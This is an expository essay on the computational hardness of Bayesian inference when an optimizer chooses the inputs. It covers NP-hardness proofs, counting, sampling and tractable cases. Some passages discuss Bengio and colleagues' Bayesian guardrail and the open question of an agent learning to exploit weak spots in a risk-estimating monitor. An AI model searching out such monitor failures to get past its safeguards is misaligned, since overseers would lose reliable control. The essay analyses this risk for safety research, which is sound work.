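# Worst-case and average-case hardness of Bayesian inference when an optimizer chooses the inputs

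## Bayesian inference, hardness and the source of the inputs

Bayesian inference is a way of working out how much to believe each of several hypotheses after seeing some data. It begins with a *prior*, a probability for each hypothesis before the data arrive. Every hypothesis also comes with a *likelihood*, the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. The data are the *evidence*, and Bayes' rule combines all this into a *posterior*, a new probability for each hypothesis:

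P(h | D) = P(h) · P(D | h) / Σ P(h′) · P(D | h′)

Here h is one hypothesis, D is the evidence, and the sum runs over every hypothesis h′ in the set.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy game with all of these parts. An agent repeatedly pulls one of ten levers, each with its own pattern of ten yes-or-no features. A hidden string of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. A lever's reward is the number of those features it has, plus random noise with a variance of one. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible strings is a hypothesis, and all have the same prior probability. Suppose a lever has three features that add to the reward under one string and only one under another, and a pull returns exactly 3. That reward is about 7.4 times as likely under the first string, so odds of 1 to 1 become 7.4 to 1.

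A computer can update all 1,024 probabilities almost instantly. But each additional feature doubles the number of strings, so with a hundred features the sum in the denominator has about 10³⁰ terms. Some models have structure that lets an algorithm skip nearly all of these terms, so a long sum isn't always hard to compute. Whether such a shortcut exists depends on the case, which is a reason to treat inference as a computational problem, like sorting or route-finding.

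A computational problem is a question with blanks, and an *instance* fills them in. For inference, an instance consists of a model (the prior and the likelihoods), some evidence and a query, such as the probability that lever 4 pays more than 5 on the next pull. The *exact posterior* is what Bayes' rule gives for that instance. The *approximate posterior* is what a feasible algorithm returns instead, for example by averaging over a random sample of hypotheses or by using a neural network trained to estimate the answer in one step.

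### Worst case and average case

An algorithm can be fast on some inputs and slow on others. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, gives the example of InsertionSort, a simple sorting algorithm. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the list if the list is already sorted, but with the square of the length in general. *Worst-case* analysis measures an algorithm by its worst performance on any input of a given size, so it classes InsertionSort as quadratic even if most of the lists to be sorted are already in order.

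Theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some efficient algorithm solves on every instance. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether some setting of the true-or-false variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Checking a proposed setting is quick, but finding one that works may mean trying a vast number. A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. If they do, every algorithm for an NP-hard problem is slow or wrong on some instances.

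Computing a posterior is NP-hard in general, but this result shows only that some instances are hard, not how many or which ones.

Average-case theory takes up that question by studying a problem together with a probability distribution over its instances. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, observe that the various definitions of "easy on average" all require the set of bad inputs to have low probability under the distribution. An algorithm that is fast on 70% of inputs and takes exponential time on the other 30% has a low median running time, but they think it would be absurd to call it efficient on average. The field settled on a definition by Leonid Levin that allows very slow instances but requires them to be rarer the slower they are. For instances of size n, the probability that the algorithm needs t steps or more must be at most p(n)/t^ε, for some polynomial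 p and some constant ε > 0.

An evaluator with a deadline needs a different version, in which the algorithm always stops on time but may not return the right answer. A *heuristic algorithm* may give wrong answers on a small share of instances. An *errorless heuristic* may answer "don't know" on a small share of instances, but is never wrong otherwise. Approximate inference algorithms used in practice usually do not answer "don't know", so a wrong posterior can look just like a right one.

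"Easy on average" always refers to a particular distribution. InsertionSort is fast on average if nearly all its input lists are already in order, and slow on average if they are in reverse order. No problem in NP that is hard in the worst case is easy on average under every distribution. Bogdanov and Trevisan present a theorem, which they credit to Levin and to Li and Vitányi, that gives a single distribution under which doing well on average is as hard as doing well in the worst case. This distribution favours strings with short descriptions by giving each string a probability of about 2^(−K), where K is the smallest combined length of a program and its input that prints the string. A hard instance that would almost never appear in a uniform draw can therefore have a non-negligible probability under this distribution if a short program can print it.

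Because of results like this, the theory mostly covers *samplable* distributions, those that some efficient randomized program can generate. This restriction is mild, since one can argue that any distribution occurring in nature should be samplable. A search procedure that runs in feasible time is itself such a program (deterministic programs are a special case), so the distribution of its outputs is also samplable.

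### An evaluator and an optimizer

Suppose a company wants a good design for something and has far more possible designs than it can build. It sets up an *evaluator*, a procedure that takes a *candidate* x and reports an estimate of E[U | x], the expected value of that candidate. U stands for how well things turn out. With the exact posterior in hand, the evaluator would compute

E[U | x] = Σ P(h | D) · E[U | x, h]

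For each hypothesis, the evaluator would work out how well the candidate would do if the hypothesis were true, weight the result by the hypothesis's posterior probability, and add up the weighted results. An *optimizer* submits many candidates to the evaluator and keeps the one with the best score. The optimizer can be as simple as a program that generates ten thousand random designs and sorts them by score, or it can be a trained network that learns from earlier scores what to propose next. The candidates could also be plans, texts or programs.

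Averaging over hypotheses has a clear advantage when the stakes are high. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers two explanations that fit the data equally well, only one of which predicts that an action will do harm. A system that commits to a single explanation has an even chance of picking the one that doesn't predict harm, while a Bayesian average gives the prediction of harm half the weight.

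One similar proposal is the guardrail in the lever game of Bengio and colleagues. In this game, a reward above some threshold makes the machine explode and ends the episode. The guardrail computes the probability of an explosion for each lever and forbids the agent any lever whose probability is too high. The guardrail only vetoes candidates, whereas the evaluator in the running example ranks them, but in both cases the result of a search for something desirable depends on an estimate from a posterior.

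The *base distribution* is the distribution of candidates before any selection by score, such as the designs the company's engineers would ordinarily draw up. The *failure set* is the set of candidates on which the approximate posterior is badly wrong.

"Badly wrong" here means far from the exact posterior. A score can also mislead because the exact posterior is itself a poor guide to the world. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two problems in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which describes Scientist AI, a design built around a neural network that estimates posterior probabilities for statements in ordinary language. They write that the posterior may be mistaken because the model is misspecified, the data are insufficient or the prior is bad, and that, separately, limited computation keeps the network from matching the posterior. More computing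 power would help only with the second problem.

The essay *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* examines whether Bayesian uncertainty protects against Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when people optimize for it. Strong Bayesian guarantees often rest on *realizability*, the assumption that at least one hypothesis in the set is true. The essay challenges this assumption on the grounds that the world is much more complicated than any distribution that a system inside it could write down. When a design with a high score performs badly, the algorithm may have made a calculation error, the model may be wrong, or the result may be bad luck, which a correct posterior allows for. In the lever game, a program can carry out the whole calculation, which rules out a calculation error. In a model with 10³⁰ hypotheses, nobody can check that way, and the failure looks the same whichever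 explanation is right.

### Three ways a candidate can enter the inference

The running example so far leaves open what the evaluator does with x. There are at least three possibilities, and they give the optimizer quite different amounts of control over the instance.

A candidate x can itself be the evidence that the evaluator conditions on. For example, x might be a report on a drug trial, from which the evaluator must infer whether the drug works. The evaluator must then compute a new posterior for every new report, and whoever writes the reports chooses what the algorithm has to condition on. The Scientist AI network has roughly this form. It estimates the probability of a statement y given the training data and a context x, which may combine many statements.

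A candidate can also be the model. If x is a program or a neural network, the evaluator may want to know how it will behave on inputs that nobody has seen yet, and the candidate then defines the probabilities. For example, *Worst-Case Analysis is Maximum-A-Posteriori Estimation* (2023) shows that finding the input on which a program uses the most resources is the same problem as finding the most probable hidden value in a suitable probabilistic model derived from the program. For an ordinary insertion sort and a list of five items, one worst input is 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, which takes 14 passes through the loop. A different program defines a different model, so the inference has to be done again from the start.

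The candidate can also be a query to a posterior that the evaluator computed once, from training data, before the optimizer started. This is the usual routine in machine learning. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) describes it in three steps: take a data set, approximate the posterior over the model's parameters, then use that posterior on new data. The 2024 guardrail proposal by Bengio and colleagues also works this way, with q(τ | D) as the approximate posterior over theories τ. To estimate the probability of an outcome given x, a system can average the theories' predictions under q, assuming that x and τ are independent given D. This means that, once D is known, the fact that someone has proposed x is no evidence about which theory is true. For harm, they want a more cautious estimate than the average, because the true theory may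 belong to a minority that predicts harm. They look for a theory that is still plausible given the data and predicts that the action is dangerous, and use the probability of harm under that theory as a likely upper bound on the risk.

A theorem about the hardness of inference from arbitrary evidence is directly relevant to an evaluator that conditions on each candidate. It is much less directly relevant to an evaluator that finished its inference before seeing any candidates, because any errors the algorithm made are already fixed and the optimizer can only find candidates that expose them. Real systems can mix the three cases. For example, an evaluator might hold a fixed posterior over how the physical world works and still have to analyse each candidate program as a new model.

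### The dispute

Everyone in this argument accepts the hardness theorems, but they disagree about whether the theorems matter to someone who runs an evaluator like the one above.

One side holds that worst-case theorems concern instances that never arise. Roughgarden writes that worst-case analysis, if it models data at all, uses a "Murphy's Law" model, in which an adversary picks the input after seeing the algorithm. He calls this "rather paranoid and incoherent" outside security applications. His best-known example is the simplex method for linear programming, the problem of maximizing a linear function under linear constraints. In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed linear programs that force the method to take exponential time, but it routinely solves programs with millions of variables. Nearly every natural version of clustering is also NP-hard, though simple algorithms do fine. He suggests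 that clustering may be hard only when it doesn't matter, because the difficult inputs may be shapeless clouds of points that nobody wants to cluster.

Researchers who study inference report much the same experience. *Tight Error Bounds for Structured Prediction* (2014) deals with models that label many connected things at once, such as all the words in a sentence. Finding the most probable labelling can be NP-hard, but heuristic methods often achieve high accuracy on test data. *Exact inference in structured prediction* (2019) also notes that inference seems easier in practice than the worst case suggests. Even people who prove hardness theorems tend to allow that hard instances may be rare in practice. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026), which contains several such theorems about Bayesian choice in economics, describes them as worst-case results and leaves the question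 of how often hard instances arise to later work.

The other side replies that a search for high scores produces hard inputs. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) contains an early version of this worry. It describes five worlds, any of which could have been ours given what had been proved at the time. In the one called Heuristica, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average for every samplable distribution. Hard instances exist there, but finding them is intractable. A schoolteacher who wants to humiliate the young Gauss might need a week to find a problem that Gauss could not solve in a day. Impagliazzo writes that real-life problems presumably don't come from an adversary willing to go to that trouble, so for practical purposes every NP problem might as well be easy, but he then questions this conclusion.

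Impagliazzo's example is chip design. To find the smallest circuit that does a certain job, a designer could first build a checker that tests whether a circuit does the job, and then search for the smallest circuit that passes. In Heuristica the checker works on most circuits, but the designer needs it to work on minimal ones, and Impagliazzo sees no reason why those should not be the ones on which it fails. Bengio and colleagues raise a similar question about their own guardrail among the open problems at the end of their 2024 paper, asking what happens if the agent learns to exploit weak spots in the network that estimates the risk. The Scientist AI paper of 2026 puts adversarial queries outside its scope.

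*rethinking hueristica* (2024), a blog post on why solvers do so well on real problems, reports a suggestion from SAT solver researchers that the hard problems are the ones somebody designed to be hard. Either side could cite this in its favor. The suggestion doesn't clearly cover the optimizer in the running example, because nobody designed the optimizer to look for hard instances, but it does choose its candidates.

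## Why computing a posterior is hard in the worst case

The theorems that both sides accept mostly concern Bayesian networks, a compact way of writing down a large probability model. A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. If an arrow runs from A to B, then A is a *parent* of B. Each variable has a table with the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete set of values is the product of one entry from each table:

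P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) · … · P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Thirty yes-or-no variables have 2³⁰ joint settings, about a billion. If no variable has more than three parents, 240 numbers are enough to describe the whole distribution.

The obvious way to answer a query is to write out the probability of every joint setting of the variables, then add up the ones that match the evidence and the query. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (Richardson, Halpern and De Sa, 2023) describes this method, which takes exponential time and space. Better algorithms exist, but unless P = NP, none of them is efficient on every network.

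### From a formula to a network

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing a posterior is hard in the worst case by showing how to turn any logical formula into a Bayesian network. As Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, networks can encode satisfiability (SAT) problems, so an algorithm that handled every network would also solve SAT. The construction is short enough to appear as a homework exercise in the University of Washington's *CSE 573 Assignment 4*.

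Take a formula with three variables:

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃)

Each bracket is a *clause*. Each variable in the formula becomes a node without parents, which is 1 (true) or 0 (false) with probability one half each. Each clause becomes a deterministic node whose parents are the variables in that clause, and which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise. An output node Y has the clause nodes as its parents and is 1 if they are all 1 and 0 otherwise.

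A node with m yes-or-no parents needs a table with 2ᵐ rows, so connecting many clauses directly to Y would make its table enormous. We can instead use a chain of nodes in which each combines the result so far with one more clause, and the last node is Y. The network is then about as large as the formula, and a computer can build it quickly.

In the example, the three coins pick one of eight settings, each with probability 1/8. If x₁ is 0, the first clause forces x₂ to be 1, and the third clause then forces x₃ to be 0. If x₁ is 1, the second clause forces x₃ to be 1, and the third then forces x₂ to be 0. So exactly two settings make the formula true, (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and P(Y = 1) = 2/8. For any formula with n variables,

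P(Y = 1) = (number of satisfying assignments) / 2ⁿ

P(Y = 1) is greater than zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable. So an algorithm that could compute P(Y = 1) on every such network, or even just tell whether it is zero, would solve SAT.

The same network is also a case of Bayes' rule. Each setting of the coins is a hypothesis with prior probability 1/2ⁿ, and the evidence is Y = 1. The likelihood is 1 for a hypothesis that satisfies the formula and 0 for any other. The denominator of Bayes' rule is P(Y = 1), the long sum that took so much computation in the lever game with a hundred features. The network is the true model by definition, so the prior and likelihoods are correct, and any error in the answer comes only from the computation.

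In this version the formula is built into the model, as when an evaluator analyses a candidate program. The formula can instead be put in the evidence, using a network with a coin for each variable and a node for every possible clause over those variables. For three variables and clauses of two variables each, there are twelve such clauses. Observing that the three clause nodes in the formula above are 1, and leaving the other nine unobserved, gives the same posterior over the coins as before. With three variables per clause, a hundred coins need about 1.3 million clause nodes, but this number grows only as the cube of the number of coins. The same model can therefore be used for every formula of a given size, and someone who controls only the evidence can still choose which SAT problem it encodes.

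### Exact inference is as hard as counting

Exact inference also counts the assignments that satisfy a formula. Multiplying P(Y = 1) by 2ⁿ gives this count, which is 2 in the example. An approximate value of P(Y = 1) is enough if its error is below 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, because rounding it to the nearest multiple of 1/2ⁿ recovers the exact probability.

Counting solutions appears to be much harder than finding one. The class of such counting problems is called #P (pronounced "sharp P"). A 1989 theorem by Seinosuke Toda, cited in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2019), shows that one call to a counting algorithm would be enough to solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy. This family contains NP and also questions with alternating conditions, such as whether a player has a first move that wins against every reply.

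*On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth 1993; journal version 1996) showed that counting solutions stays hard even for formulas whose satisfiability is easy to decide. For example, setting every variable to true satisfies any formula that never uses "not", but counting the solutions of such formulas is still intractable, even if each variable appears only a few times. Exact inference can therefore be hard even when solutions are easy to find.

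This difficulty remains even in simple networks. Kwisthout and de Campos's 2015 conference tutorial, *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks*, uses Roth's result on two-layer networks with fair coins in the top layer, "or" nodes in the bottom layer, and no evidence. Even deciding whether a probability in such a network exceeds a given threshold is as hard as deciding whether most settings of a formula's variables satisfy it.

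Exact inference is also no harder than counting. Chakraborty and colleagues describe how to translate any inference query into a set of counting problems, so an efficient algorithm for either task would give one for the other.

### An approximate posterior can be hard too

An evaluator rarely needs a probability to thirty decimal places. If an answer within 0.01 is enough, the rounding trick fails and the counting argument no longer applies. But Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that even approximating a posterior is hard.

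*Absolute error* is the distance between an estimate and the true probability. An algorithm that always answers 0.5 has an absolute error of at most 0.5. Dagum and Luby proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an absolute error below 0.5 on every instance. Kwisthout notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2016) that their proof needs only one observed variable and at most three parents per node.

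The argument uses the network from Cooper's construction, with Y = 1 as the evidence. Suppose an algorithm can estimate P(x₁ = 1 | Y = 1) with an error below 0.5. If every satisfying assignment has x₁ = 0, the true value is 0, so the estimate must be below 0.5. If every one has x₁ = 1, the true value is 1, so the estimate must be above 0.5. An estimate of 0.5 or more therefore means that at least one satisfying assignment has x₁ = 1, and a lower estimate means that at least one has x₁ = 0. We then set x₁ to 1 in the first case or 0 in the second, by replacing its coin with a constant, and repeat the process for x₂. After n rounds, every variable has a value.

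In the example, half of the satisfying assignments have x₁ = 1, so the exact posterior is 0.5 and the algorithm may return almost anything. If it returns 0.9, x₁ is set to 1 and the only satisfying assignment left is (1, 0, 1). The exact posterior for x₂ = 1 is then 0, so the estimate must be below 0.5 and x₂ is set to 0. The exact posterior for x₃ = 1 is 1, so x₃ is set to 1. If the first estimate had been 0.1, the same steps would have led to (0, 1, 0). Very poor estimates can therefore still lead to a solution, as long as they never set a variable to a value that no remaining solution has.

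If the formula has no satisfying assignment, the evidence is impossible and the posterior is undefined, so the algorithm may return anything. The last step therefore checks the finished assignment against the formula, and the check fails only if there is no solution. An efficient algorithm with an error guarantee below 0.5 would thus solve SAT.

Randomized algorithms are not expected to avoid this hardness either. An algorithm that meets the error bound only with high probability can repeat each estimate until a mistake in any of the n rounds is unlikely. It might still occasionally miss a solution, but it would never report one that doesn't exist. Huggins explains that if such an algorithm were efficient, every problem in NP would have an efficient randomized algorithm, which complexity theorists do not expect.

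In the example of the company with too many designs, suppose a design is worth 100 if x₁ = 1 and 0 otherwise. Its exact score is 100 times the posterior probability that x₁ = 1. The theorem rules out any efficient evaluator that guarantees a score within 49 points of the exact one on every instance.

Noise alone does not make inference easy. The clause nodes follow their parents with complete certainty, whereas real models are noisy, and Huggins takes these results to mean that near-deterministic variables cause the difficulty. But Kwisthout cites a later result by Dagum and Luby, from 1997, for networks in which changing the values of a variable's parents can alter its probabilities only by some small factor. Guaranteeing an absolute error below 0.5 in these networks is still NP-hard if the evidence may cover many variables, because many weak observations can together be as informative as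 one strong one. It is not NP-hard if the evidence covers only a few variables.

### Sampling and rare evidence

Without evidence, approximation really is easy. A program can run the network forward by tossing the coins at the top and then drawing each later variable from its table, given the values its parents have already received. After many runs, the share in which the query came true is an estimate of its probability. Hoeffding's bound, a standard inequality about averages of independent samples, gives a number of runs N that is enough for an error of at most ε with a failure probability of at most δ:

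N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Keeping the error within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 runs. The number of variables doesn't appear in the formula, so a network with a million variables needs no more runs than a network with ten, although each run takes longer.

This doesn't contradict Cooper's theorem. If a formula has 30 variables and one satisfying assignment, P(Y = 1) is 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion, so an estimate of 0 is well within the permitted error. But 0 is also the correct answer for a formula with no satisfying assignment. To tell the two cases apart, an algorithm needs a bound on its *relative error*, meaning that its estimate is within some factor of the truth. Computing such an estimate is NP-hard even without evidence, whatever the factor, because the estimate must be zero exactly when the true probability is zero.

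Once there is evidence, the simplest method is *rejection sampling*, which runs the network forward as before and throws away every run that disagrees with the evidence. The program still needs about 18,400 runs that agree, so if the evidence has probability p, it has to make about 18,400/p runs in total. That is 184,000 runs when p is 1/10 and about 2 × 10¹³ when p is 2⁻³⁰, which would take about 230 days at a million runs per second. The formula with a single satisfying assignment produces evidence exactly this rare. Trying all 2³⁰ settings of its variables would take about 18,000 times fewer steps than rejection sampling.

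Other samplers waste less work by steering their runs towards the evidence, and some do much better on many networks, but Dagum and Luby's theorem applies to them too. Kwisthout notes that rejection sampling is efficient for any fixed absolute error if the evidence has a probability above some fixed level. So a posterior is hard to approximate to within such an error only if the evidence is rare.

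Rare evidence doesn't always make a posterior hard to compute. Any record of thirty independent fair coin tosses has probability 2⁻³⁰, but the posterior probability of heads on the next toss is still one half, and finding it takes no sampling. The SAT network is difficult because its evidence is rare and also makes the coins depend on one another in a way that offers no obvious shortcut. An evaluator that conditions on a report about a drug trial will nearly always have rare evidence, since almost any particular text of a few hundred words is extremely improbable under a model of what people might write. Rejection sampling would need far too many samples, and whether another method works depends on the model and the report.

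### What approximation gains

Counting is easier when the answer need not be exact, but how much easier depends on the kind of error allowed. Chakraborty and colleagues compared several relaxed versions of counting by asking which become feasible for a program that can call a perfect SAT solver, a standard they chose because real SAT solvers have improved so much over three decades. Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani had shown in 1986 that a randomized program with such a solver can feasibly estimate the count to within a small factor, and programs of this type have handled formulas with almost a million variables.

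A posterior is a ratio, P(h, e)/P(e), where h is the queried value and e is the evidence. Estimating the numerator and the denominator each to within a factor of 1 + ε is about as hard as SAT, and the ratio of the two estimates is within a factor of (1 + ε)² of the posterior. Approximating a posterior in this way is therefore also about as hard as SAT, while computing it exactly is as hard as counting satisfying assignments.

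Allowing a large absolute error in the count may not make counting any easier. For a formula with n variables, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a count guaranteed to be within 2^(n/2 − 2) of the true value is as hard to get as the exact count. For n = 100, that tolerance is about 280 trillion. They first pad the formula so that its number of satisfying assignments, N, is large, and then join two copies that share no variables. The pair has N² satisfying assignments, and an estimate of N² that is off by at most N/2 gives N exactly after taking the square root and rounding. The theorem is compatible with the success of forward sampling at an error of 0.01, because 280 trillion is a far smaller share of all 2¹⁰⁰ settings.

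Many methods in everyday use have no error bound of either kind. One example is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves at random among the hypotheses and visits probable ones more often. In theory it may need exponentially many steps to converge, and practitioners usually stop it long before that. Chakraborty and colleagues leave such methods out of their comparison. They accept that these methods often work well, but consider inference without an error bound inappropriate for uses such as diagnosing a life-threatening disease when the treatment is risky. They also acknowledge that algorithms with bad worst-case guarantees have done well on benchmarks, and call for research into why.

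### Calling it approximate

Many cognitive scientists model human perception, language learning and reasoning as Bayesian inference. Critics object that a brain can't solve NP-hard problems in a realistic amount of time, and a common reply is that the brain only approximates the Bayesian answer. In a 2011 letter to a journal editor, *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue that this reply is inadequate.

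Their example is the *most probable explanation*, the joint setting of all the hypotheses that has the highest probability given the observations. Finding it is NP-hard, and so is finding a setting whose probability is close to the highest, or one whose probability is at least q, for any q between 0 and 1. The evaluator averages over hypotheses rather than picking the best one, so these theorems don't directly apply to its task. Dagum and Luby's theorem supports the same argument for posterior probabilities.

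Kwisthout and colleagues conclude that claims of efficient approximation in cognitive science are "mathematically unfounded and often provably unjustified". They argue that calling a Bayesian model's computations approximate does not by itself make the model tractable. They do not deny that minds approximate Bayesian computations, and they think brains probably use all sorts of quick-and-dirty algorithms. Nor do they want to discredit Bayesian models or suggest that nobody can make them tractable.

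They know that this will sound odd to a modeller whose approximate algorithm runs fast and gives good answers. They explain that the model as stated covers every possible input, but the algorithm does well only on some. They recommend that modellers specify a restricted set of inputs, give a reason to think that real inputs belong to it, and prove that the computation is tractable there. For example, limiting how densely the variables in a network are connected makes even the exact most probable explanation easy to compute.

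The company could follow this advice for the designs its engineers usually draw, but it would need a separate reason to think that the designs an optimizer finds belong to the same restricted set.

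## Why Bayesian inference often works in practice

The hardness proofs use networks that encode logical formulas. A network that relates diseases to symptoms may lack the features that make this encoding possible. Theorists have proved that inference is feasible under several conditions, and these results are the best evidence that the worst-case theorems are a misleading guide to practice.

### Networks that are nearly trees

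Consider a chain of a hundred yes-or-no variables, each depending only on the one before it. The obvious way to find the probability that the last variable is 1 is to add up 2⁹⁹ products. But a program can rearrange the sum. For three variables,

P(x₃) = Σ P(x₃ | x₂) · ( Σ P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₁) )

where the outer sum runs over x₂ and the inner one over x₁. The inner sum depends only on x₂, so the program can compute it for both values of x₂, store the two numbers and forget x₁. Repeating this along the whole chain takes 99 steps of four multiplications each, or about 400 multiplications.

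This method is called *variable elimination*. In a general network, eliminating a variable means multiplying together all the tables that include it and summing over its values. The result is a new table over all the other variables in those tables, and it can be enormous.

*Treewidth* measures how large they have to get. Its definition uses the network's graph, with the directions of the arrows ignored and an edge added between any two variables that have a child in common. A *tree decomposition* arranges overlapping groups of variables in a tree, so that any two variables joined by an edge appear together in some group and the groups containing any given variable form a connected part of the tree. The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any decomposition. The chain has a treewidth of 1, because groups of two neighbouring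 variables are enough. If all n variables are joined to one another, some group must contain all of them, so the treewidth is n − 1.

With a good elimination order, the number of steps grows roughly as cᵗ · n, where c is the number of values a variable can take, t is the treewidth and n is the number of variables. For a thousand yes-or-no variables, that is about a million steps at a treewidth of 10 and about 10¹⁸ at a treewidth of 50.

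This guarantee holds for any evidence, so someone who controls only the evidence cannot make inference slow in a network of low treewidth, although someone who controls the model can.

Many useful networks don't have low treewidth. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (Gao, 2012) gives the example of QMR-DT, a medical network with about 600 diseases in one layer and about 4,000 symptoms in another. Each symptom is connected to every disease that can cause it. The computer scientist Michael Jordan and a co-author describe exact inference in the QMR network as infeasible for all but a small set of cases, and they developed an approximation instead. Kwisthout notes that bounded treewidth is necessary for efficient exact inference, and also sufficient if variables have few values. Inference in a densely connected network can still be easy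 if the numbers in its tables happen to be simple, but the graph alone doesn't guarantee this.

### Networks without near-certainties

Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, proved that approximation is feasible in networks without extreme conditional probabilities. Each value of a variable has a highest and a lowest probability across all settings of the variable's parents. The *local variance bound*, B, is the largest ratio of highest to lowest in the network. If a symptom has probability 0.002 in people with a disease and 0.001 in everyone else, the ratio is 2. A clause node in Cooper's construction is true with probability 0 under some settings of its parents and 1 under others, so its ratio is infinite.

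Their algorithm is a variant of *likelihood weighting*, which fixes the observed variables at their observed values and samples only the others. Each run is weighted by the probability of the observations given the values drawn for their parents, and the average weight estimates the probability of the evidence. Suppose a patient has five symptoms like the one above. The evidence then has a probability of at most 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so rejection sampling would need at least 3 × 10¹³ runs, on average, to produce one that matches it. But the weights of any two runs in likelihood weighting differ by a factor of at most 2⁵ = 32, so their average converges quickly.

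Pradhan and Dagum (1996), in *Optimal Monte Carlo Estimation of Belief Network Inference*, give a bound on the number of runs needed for a relative error of ε with failure probability δ:

N ≤ (4Bᵏ / ε²) · ln(2/δ)

Here k is the number of observed and queried variables. If B is 2 and both ε and δ are 0.05, the upper bound is about 190,000 runs for five variables and about 2 × 10¹⁴ for 35.

The algorithm can stop before making that many runs. It divides each weight by its largest possible value, adds up the results, and stops when the total passes a threshold, which is about 4,450 for these error levels. Easy cases finish early, and in a difficult case the user can see how far the total is from the threshold.

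Pradhan and Dagum tested this on a medical network with 146 variables, for which they could compute exact answers. They created 65 cases by sampling from the network, with an average of 34.5 observations each, and cut the algorithm off at 50,000 iterations. The mean relative error was 2.1%, compared with 30% for ordinary likelihood weighting with the same number of iterations. About 11% of the answers missed the 5% target, but for all but one of these the algorithm had completed less than 30% of the recommended iterations, so the user had a warning. Most answers were accurate after far fewer iterations than the worst-case bound allows for, because weights usually vary much less than they could. However, the cases came from the network, so they were typical of the model.

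The condition excludes logical rules and most programs, in which each step follows from the last with certainty. It also helps little when the evidence covers many variables, as in a drug-trial report several hundred words long.

Randomness can make inference easier even in very dense networks. *Inference in Multilayer Networks via Large Deviation Bounds* studies variables with many parents. The combined effect of the parents is often close to its average. The paper's algorithms compute upper and lower bounds on a probability, and these bounds become exact as the number of parents grows. Variable elimination would be impractical in such networks, because a variable with many parents makes the treewidth large.

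### Answers with short proofs

SAT solvers accept any formula but are fast only on some, roughly those whose answer has a short proof. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (Ge, Juba and Nilsson, 2025) takes the same approach to statements about probabilities.

Their running example is about Mark Antony. Suppose that two rivals in a love triangle are at war with a probability of at least 0.75, and that Antony and Octavian are certainly rivals over Cleopatra. Let W be 1 if Antony and Octavian are at war and 0 if not, and let L be 1 if the love triangle exists and 0 if not. A simplified version of their proof uses the identity

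W − 0.75 = W(1 − L) + (WL − 0.75L) + 0.75(L − 1)

The term W(1 − L) is never negative. The expected value of WL − 0.75L is at least 0 by the rule about rivals, and the last term is 0 because L is certainly 1. So the probability of war is at least 0.75.

The full method looks for proofs that combine the given facts with squares, which can't be negative. The *degree* of a proof is, roughly, the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term. A computer can search all these proofs in polynomial time for any fixed degree and any fixed limit on how many people or things a single rule can mention. This holds even with infinitely many people, because the ones without names are interchangeable, so a few can represent the rest.

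Some problems have only high-degree proofs. The degree may have to grow in proportion to the number of variables, and the search then takes exponential time. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows in advance which degree will be enough, and that users of SAT solvers have the same difficulty. The method's language also cannot express that two variables are independent, which is what a missing arrow in a Bayesian network represents, so the method gives a range that is valid for every distribution consistent with the facts, rather than the network's posterior. If the degree is too low, the range is still correct but may be too wide to be useful.

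### Where random instances become hard

We can't tell from these conditions how common easy instances are. One way to find out is to generate instances at random and vary a parameter, such as the number of clauses per variable in a SAT formula. As that ratio rises, the formulas change abruptly from almost all satisfiable to almost all unsatisfiable. When each clause has three variables, the change happens at about 4.27 clauses per variable.

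Gao notes that the hardest instances usually occur at this transition. Formulas with far fewer clauses have many solutions, while a search tends to reach contradictions early when there are far more clauses. Researchers who want difficult benchmarks therefore generate them at the threshold. If real formulas were like random ones, most people would rarely encounter one in this narrow range by accident.

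Gao's own theorems about random networks are less comforting. They cover two-layer networks like QMR-DT, with n diseases and m symptoms, in which each symptom has d randomly chosen diseases as its parents. As n grows, the treewidth almost certainly stays small if

m/n < 1 / (d(d − 1))

and almost certainly grows in proportion to n if

m/n > ln 2 / (d ln 3 − ln(1 + 2ᵈ))

For d = 3 these limits are about 0.17 and 0.63. With 600 diseases, the change would come between about 100 and 380 symptoms, although the theorem strictly applies only in the limit of very large networks. Methods based on treewidth are impractical for nearly all denser networks, so in this case the easy region is the narrow one.

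An algorithm can ignore any symptom that nobody has checked, because the probabilities of that symptom's values add up to one whatever diseases the patient has. The difficulty of inference therefore depends on the number of symptoms in the evidence, and the same network can be easy for a patient with a few recorded findings and hard for one with many. If each symptom has ten possible causes, inference becomes hard somewhere between 7 and 103 findings. Whoever supplies the evidence in such a network can turn an easy instance into a hard one.

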